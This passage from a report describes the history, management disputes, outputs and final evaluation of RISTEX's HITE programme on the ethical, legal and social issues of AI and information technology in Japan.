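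A second British funder, the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), joined for the call itself. Japanese reviewers first assessed the proposals on paper and in interviews, as in earlier years, but this time they rejected only 2 of the 31 applicants before the interviews. A joint board in London considered all 29 others and made the real choice. Each country supplied four assessors and a chair. The Japanese assessors were Kokuryo, Shiroyama and two of HITE's advisers. Yuko Harayama of Tohoku University chaired the Japanese side, and Simon Collinson of the University of Birmingham chaired the British side.

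The board chose six projects. Their subjects were AI in healthcare, privacy and trust, AI in the legal system, unpaid housework, legal responsibility, and software that reads people's emotions in cities. On average they received less from HITE than earlier projects, presumably because the British funders paid for the British teams.

These projects began in January 2020. At RISTEX's usual length of three years, they would have run until the end of 2022, nine months after HITE was due to close, so RISTEX extended the programme by two years.

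In December 2018, more than a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, the managers mentioned a possible extension of one or two years and linked it to the joint call. The pandemic was therefore not the reason for the extension, although it used up much of the extra time. It spread just as the six projects started, and restrictions on travel and meetings delayed their work. RISTEX gave them more time, in most cases about a year. One finished in March 2023, two in September and three in December. Shoji's project, by then more than five years old, was the only one still running when HITE closed on 31 March 2024.

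The extension added no newer subjects because HITE made no calls after fiscal 2019. It had therefore chosen all its projects almost three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Kokuryo acknowledged in the final report that HITE never issued a call aimed directly at generative AI.

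## How HITE differed from other RISTEX programmes, and how it was judged

Most of the programmes RISTEX started in the early 2010s dealt with problems that people could already see, such as Japan's ageing population and its towns' exposure to disasters. RISTEX's list of programmes includes "Redesigning Communities for Aged Society" (fiscal 2010 to 2015), "Creating Community-based Robust and Resilient Society" (fiscal 2012 to 2018) and one on safety in changing public and private spaces (fiscal 2015 to 2022). HITE's applicants, by contrast, first had to work out what might go wrong.

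In the usual method described in RISTEX's brochure, researchers try out a remedy where the problem occurs and write it up as a prototype for other places to adopt. RISTEX also ran separate programmes to help with adoption, the last of which closed in fiscal 2020.

| | Usual problem-solving programme | HITE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A social problem that planners choose before the first call | A technology whose problems are partly unknown |
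| Intended product | Remedies that other places can copy | A co-evolution platform for finding and discussing problems |
| Stakeholders | People who live or work with the problem | Developers, officials and future users, some unaware that they have a stake |
| Goal | Set at the start | Left open, for the projects to help define |

At least one HITE project could have fitted into the ageing programme. Koji Kitamura of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology led a project on AI that monitors people in nursing care, and on why care staff trust it too much or too little. The project had a site, users and an existing problem to address. But other HITE teams had trouble finding partners. In comments the managers quoted in 2018, grantees said it was unclear which people or organisations to approach, and that the programme had not involved enough of the technology's suppliers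 and users.

### Precedents within RISTEX

RISTEX had run a programme on information technology before HITE. Its list of programmes includes "Information Technology and Society" (fiscal 2003 to 2010) and "Science Technology and Humanity" (fiscal 2005 to 2012), as well as the older programme on brain science. HITE's managers did not include the information technology programme among their examples of earlier Japanese work in the field.

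The final report states that in 2016 no programme in Japan raised issues about new technology, developed concepts for discussing them and tried to build a platform for feeding the results back to society. This may be true of the three activities combined, and the platform does seem to have been new, but the subject was not new. HITE is better described as a return to a kind of programme that RISTEX had let lapse, since its three earlier ones had all ended by March 2013.

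RISTEX had already allowed for a programme like HITE in its November 2013 policy on the future of its research, which the managers quoted in RISTEX's interim report. In the policy, RISTEX acknowledged that science and technology were raising new ethical, legal and social problems. It called for closer work with the rest of JST, and for research on the "socialisation" of technology from the natural sciences. But it expected this research to contribute to solving problems and to innovation, and the quoted passage contains no guidance for a programme whose problems have not yet been identified.

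### The dispute over fixed goals

The managers took up this difficulty at the end of the interim report, in December 2018. They objected to a diagram in which RISTEX presented its work as a straight line from planners choosing a problem, to researchers producing a prototype, to a support programme bringing it into use. The managers argued that this order does not work for fast-moving technology, because it is too late to start on a technology's problems once people are using it, and the technology that planners had in mind may be out of date soon after a programme begins. They therefore saw finding the problem as part of the research.

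They said the same of the society a programme aims for. In their view, information technology and neuroscience were weakening the idea of the autonomous individual, on which modern democracy rests. They wanted scholars in the humanities and social sciences to help create new values as well as solve short-term problems.

The managers called HITE's approach "problem exploration plus co-evolution", as opposed to "problem-solving plus implementation". They compared it to agile software development, in which a team changes the specification as it learns. RISTEX's guidelines for applicants and its interim report template suited only programmes with a fixed problem and goal. The managers had to report progress towards that goal in the template, which they found very hard to fill in. They asked RISTEX to recognise two types of programme and to evaluate them differently.

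RISTEX does not seem to have done so. The final report has largely the same headings as the interim one, including one on concrete goals for solving the problem, and the evaluation committee also used these headings.

The managers were right that they could not define every problem in advance, since nobody planning a programme in 2015 could have specified the questions that ChatGPT would raise. Their case for leaving goals open is weaker, because agile teams still decide what the next version of their software must do, and then test it. HITE's managers revised their call after a year but did not say what would count as a working platform. In 2018 they gave two alternative goals, one of which was to recommend that a platform was needed, and they could meet that goal by writing the recommendation.

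The committee completed RISTEX's interim evaluation on 29 March 2019. Its members later recalled, in RISTEX's final evaluation, that they had told the managers that a society with *najimi* was an abstract goal and hard to understand. At least one participant had similarly complained in 2018 that the managers' keywords were somewhat blurred. The managers had also conceded that they did not yet know how to bring the projects' results together in a platform. They had not started working out how to get those results into the next science and technology plan or the national school curriculum.

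### The 2023 definition of najimi

The managers published their own definition in December 2023, less than four months before HITE closed. They defined *najimi* as a state in which developing technology and improving society go forward together as a matter of course, and in which people have the means to resolve conflicts between the technology and the society they want, whether or not they have resolved them yet.

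In the discussions behind the definition, at a meeting to sum up the programme, one adviser described *najimi* as a precarious balance that people have to maintain. Another spoke of something that rattles for a while but keeps running. Advisers mentioned mRNA vaccines and generative AI as technologies that people were learning to live with before anyone had fully verified them. Teams from about a third of the projects that had submitted final reports also saw *najimi* as a moving balance, which the platform would help to maintain.

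This answers part of the committee's complaint. It explains why the managers had refused to describe an ideal society, since a balance of this kind has no final form. But the definition is not much easier to test than the original phrase. A society with unresolved conflicts could meet it if it had the means to resolve them, and the managers did not say how to recognise those means. They also kept the projects' own definitions confidential so that researchers could write freely. Outsiders therefore cannot see what the other two-thirds thought.

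During the same discussions, someone suggested that *najimi* was close to AI alignment, research on making AI systems follow the goals, preferences or ethical principles people intend. In RISTEX's final activity report, the managers described alignment as a technical design matter but said it was deeply connected with *najimi* and that the link needed more discussion.

Alignment research mainly tries to change the AI system, while *najimi* also involves change in people. In a message for HITE's first booklet, JST's *Human-Information Technology Ecosystem Vol.01*, Kokuryo wrote that people, too, should improve their understanding of technology and their ability to use it safely. *Najimi* also covers laws and institutions. The remark came too late to influence any of HITE's grants and is better read as a suggestion for later research than as a description of what the programme did.

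### HITE as its own platform

The managers also decided what the co-evolution platform was. They concluded that it was HITE itself. They listed six functions that such a platform needs:

- foreseeing issues and imagining possible futures
- creating shared concepts
- discussing the issues
- communicating with the public
- looking for practical answers with outside partners
- building a network of people

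They matched each function to things HITE had done. For the first, they cited Yuichi Washida's work at Hitotsubashi University on foresight methods, which several companies had used in workshops, and Hirotaka Osawa's use of science fiction to describe technologies that do not yet exist. They admitted that some projects had planned to build software for the platform but had given up on deploying it.

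The list may well help whoever designs the next programme, but it is less satisfactory as an answer to whether HITE reached its goal. If the programme was itself the platform, HITE met its goal simply by running, and the platform lost its funding on 31 March 2024. JST's original plan had depended on the platform outlasting the programme.

### An editor and outside partners

HITE's most unusual appointment was probably Arina Tsukada, the editor who named the programme. RISTEX's managers hired Tsukada to produce the website, the logo and a series of booklets, which had reached five volumes by January 2023. They had noticed that official questions, such as how to contribute to Society 5.0, did not inspire researchers. They wanted an editor to rephrase such questions to make people curious, and to bring project teams together for published conversations.

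JST's first booklet gives an example from January 2017. Toru Nishigaki, one of HITE's advisers, blamed the failure of Japanese AI projects in the 1980s mainly on engineers who gave too little thought to what AI meant and how it would affect society. Dominique Chen, an internet entrepreneur working on one of the first projects, said that companies pursuing short-term profit had no incentive to ask what technology means for people in the longer term. Arisa Ema thought it more important to find questions that everyone could work on than to offer solutions, which was much the same case the managers made in their protest to RISTEX almost two years later.

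The clearest result came from three projects, which HITE chose separately in 2017, on who is responsible when AI causes an accident. Takako Yoshida approached the question from psychology and brain science, Minoru Asada's team from law, and Kazuya Matsuura from philosophy. Soon after the awards, the managers brought them together for a conversation for a booklet. The three teams agreed that criminal law has difficulty with autonomous machines because it assumes a person who freely controls an object, and they later held joint seminars. In November 2018, HITE and a Nagoya University team held a study meeting on criminal liability for self-driving cars, attended by about 80 people, including JST's president. The committee later said that only HITE could have produced this collaboration.

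Tsukada also worked on Masahiko Shoji's media project, which held an exhibition on death and technology in November 2021. The railway company Tokyu staged a new version in 2022 that drew nearly 10,000 visitors. The turnout is good evidence that HITE could attract the public, but not that visitors' opinions reached any developer or official.

HITE also held a joint call with Britain, which the managers believed was RISTEX's first with a foreign funder. The committee wrote that earlier programmes had done nothing like it.

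HITE's managers and researchers also worked with two of JST's technology programmes. One was a project under ERATO, a JST scheme for large research projects, in which Yuji Ikegaya's team combined brains with AI, for example by implanting sensor chips in rats. In July 2019 the JST department in charge asked RISTEX for help with the project's ethics. HITE's advisers feared that the public would think ethics was now HITE's job, or that HITE was there to protect the scientists from criticism, so the two sides first agreed on written rules that kept them independent. They later surveyed 2,000 members of the public and 108 researchers, and published a joint statement on the ethics of the research. The other partner was Goal 1 of the government's Moonshot programme, which aims by 2050 to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time, partly through remotely controlled avatars. After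 two years of meetings, HITE's team proposed a new measure of labour productivity. The ordinary measure divides output by the labour used, so it can fall when less productive workers, such as some older or disabled people, take jobs. The team's measure avoids this by dividing output by the whole population, but for a whole country that is the same as output per head, which economists already use. The team had also hoped to include well-being in the measure but found it too difficult.

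### The grantees' answers

Sixteen of the 24 projects replied to the 2023 questionnaire. Eleven said their research would not have happened without HITE, and 8 said HITE had speeded it up. Thirteen said they had met more researchers through the programme, and 11 said they had met more people outside research.

The 11 projects that agreed make up 46% of all projects in the programme, and the share would rise to 79% if the eight that did not respond had also agreed. HITE therefore probably made a real difference to a large part of the research it funded, if the grantees judged their own prospects correctly. The answers are hard to interpret more precisely because projects could tick several boxes, and at least three of the 16 that responded said both that HITE had speeded up their research and that it would not have happened otherwise. The managers also published only some of the results.

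### The final evaluation

In RISTEX's final evaluation, published on 15 April 2024, the committee called the 2016 launch very timely and praised the management, especially the revised calls, the residential meetings and the booklets. It accepted the work on *najimi* as a convincing response to its earlier complaint, and thought that leaving the term open might have attracted a wider range of proposals.

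The committee was more critical of the platform. It found the goal too vague for anyone to discuss whether HITE had met it or, if not, why. HITE ended with a set of prototypes that showed parts of the idea could work. The managers also did not make clear in their report how they had judged the results of individual projects, or where they thought the programme as a whole had fallen short.

The committee probably gave HITE too much credit for its outside partnerships. It wrote that ERATO and Moonshot had come to HITE because of qualities that other programmes lacked. But the managers gave a simpler reason in ERATO's case: HITE was the only RISTEX programme dealing with ELSI when JST asked for help.

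In the final report's section on unexpected outcomes, the managers wrote that there were none in particular. This is odd for a programme whose design relied on contact between different people producing unplanned results. Under the same heading, the committee wrote that the managers and researchers could have said more about generative AI, even though HITE's calls had ended in 2019.

The committee partly accepted the managers' argument about fixed goals. Some members doubted that RISTEX's practice of working backwards from a picture of the desired society always suits scientific research. The committee asked RISTEX to consider letting future programmes reorganise their projects or extend their terms as technology changes.

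The managers had found no way to keep the platform going. They thought an independent association would need a strong and steady sponsor, and that university courses would depend on each university. ERATO, Moonshot and the property company Mori Building, which had hosted joint seminars, had each paid part of the cost of working with HITE, but far less than the platform needed. The managers thought sharing contacts and methods with the ELSI centres that some universities were opening was realistic. Otherwise, they could only ask RISTEX to keep funding similar work. The committee supported the request and called the lack of lasting support a fundamental problem for Japan's science and innovation policy.

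### What RISTEX funded next

In fiscal 2020, well before HITE ended, RISTEX launched HITE's closest successor, Responsible Innovation with Conscience and Agility (RInCA), which funds research on the ELSI of new technologies in general and trains people to do it. HITE's managers had asked for a similar extension beyond information technology in 2018. The committee referred to RInCA as a successor, and HITE planned its last residential meeting jointly with RInCA, partly to pass on its network. But in 2024 the committee still saw a need for continuing funds to build on HITE's results, so it evidently did not think RInCA had met that need.

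The two newest programmes on RISTEX's list are Digital Social Trust, from fiscal 2023, and Care-based Social System, from fiscal 2025. Neither has AI in its title or is listed as a continuation of HITE. Some of their projects may still study AI, since trust in digital society and care overlap with subjects HITE funded.
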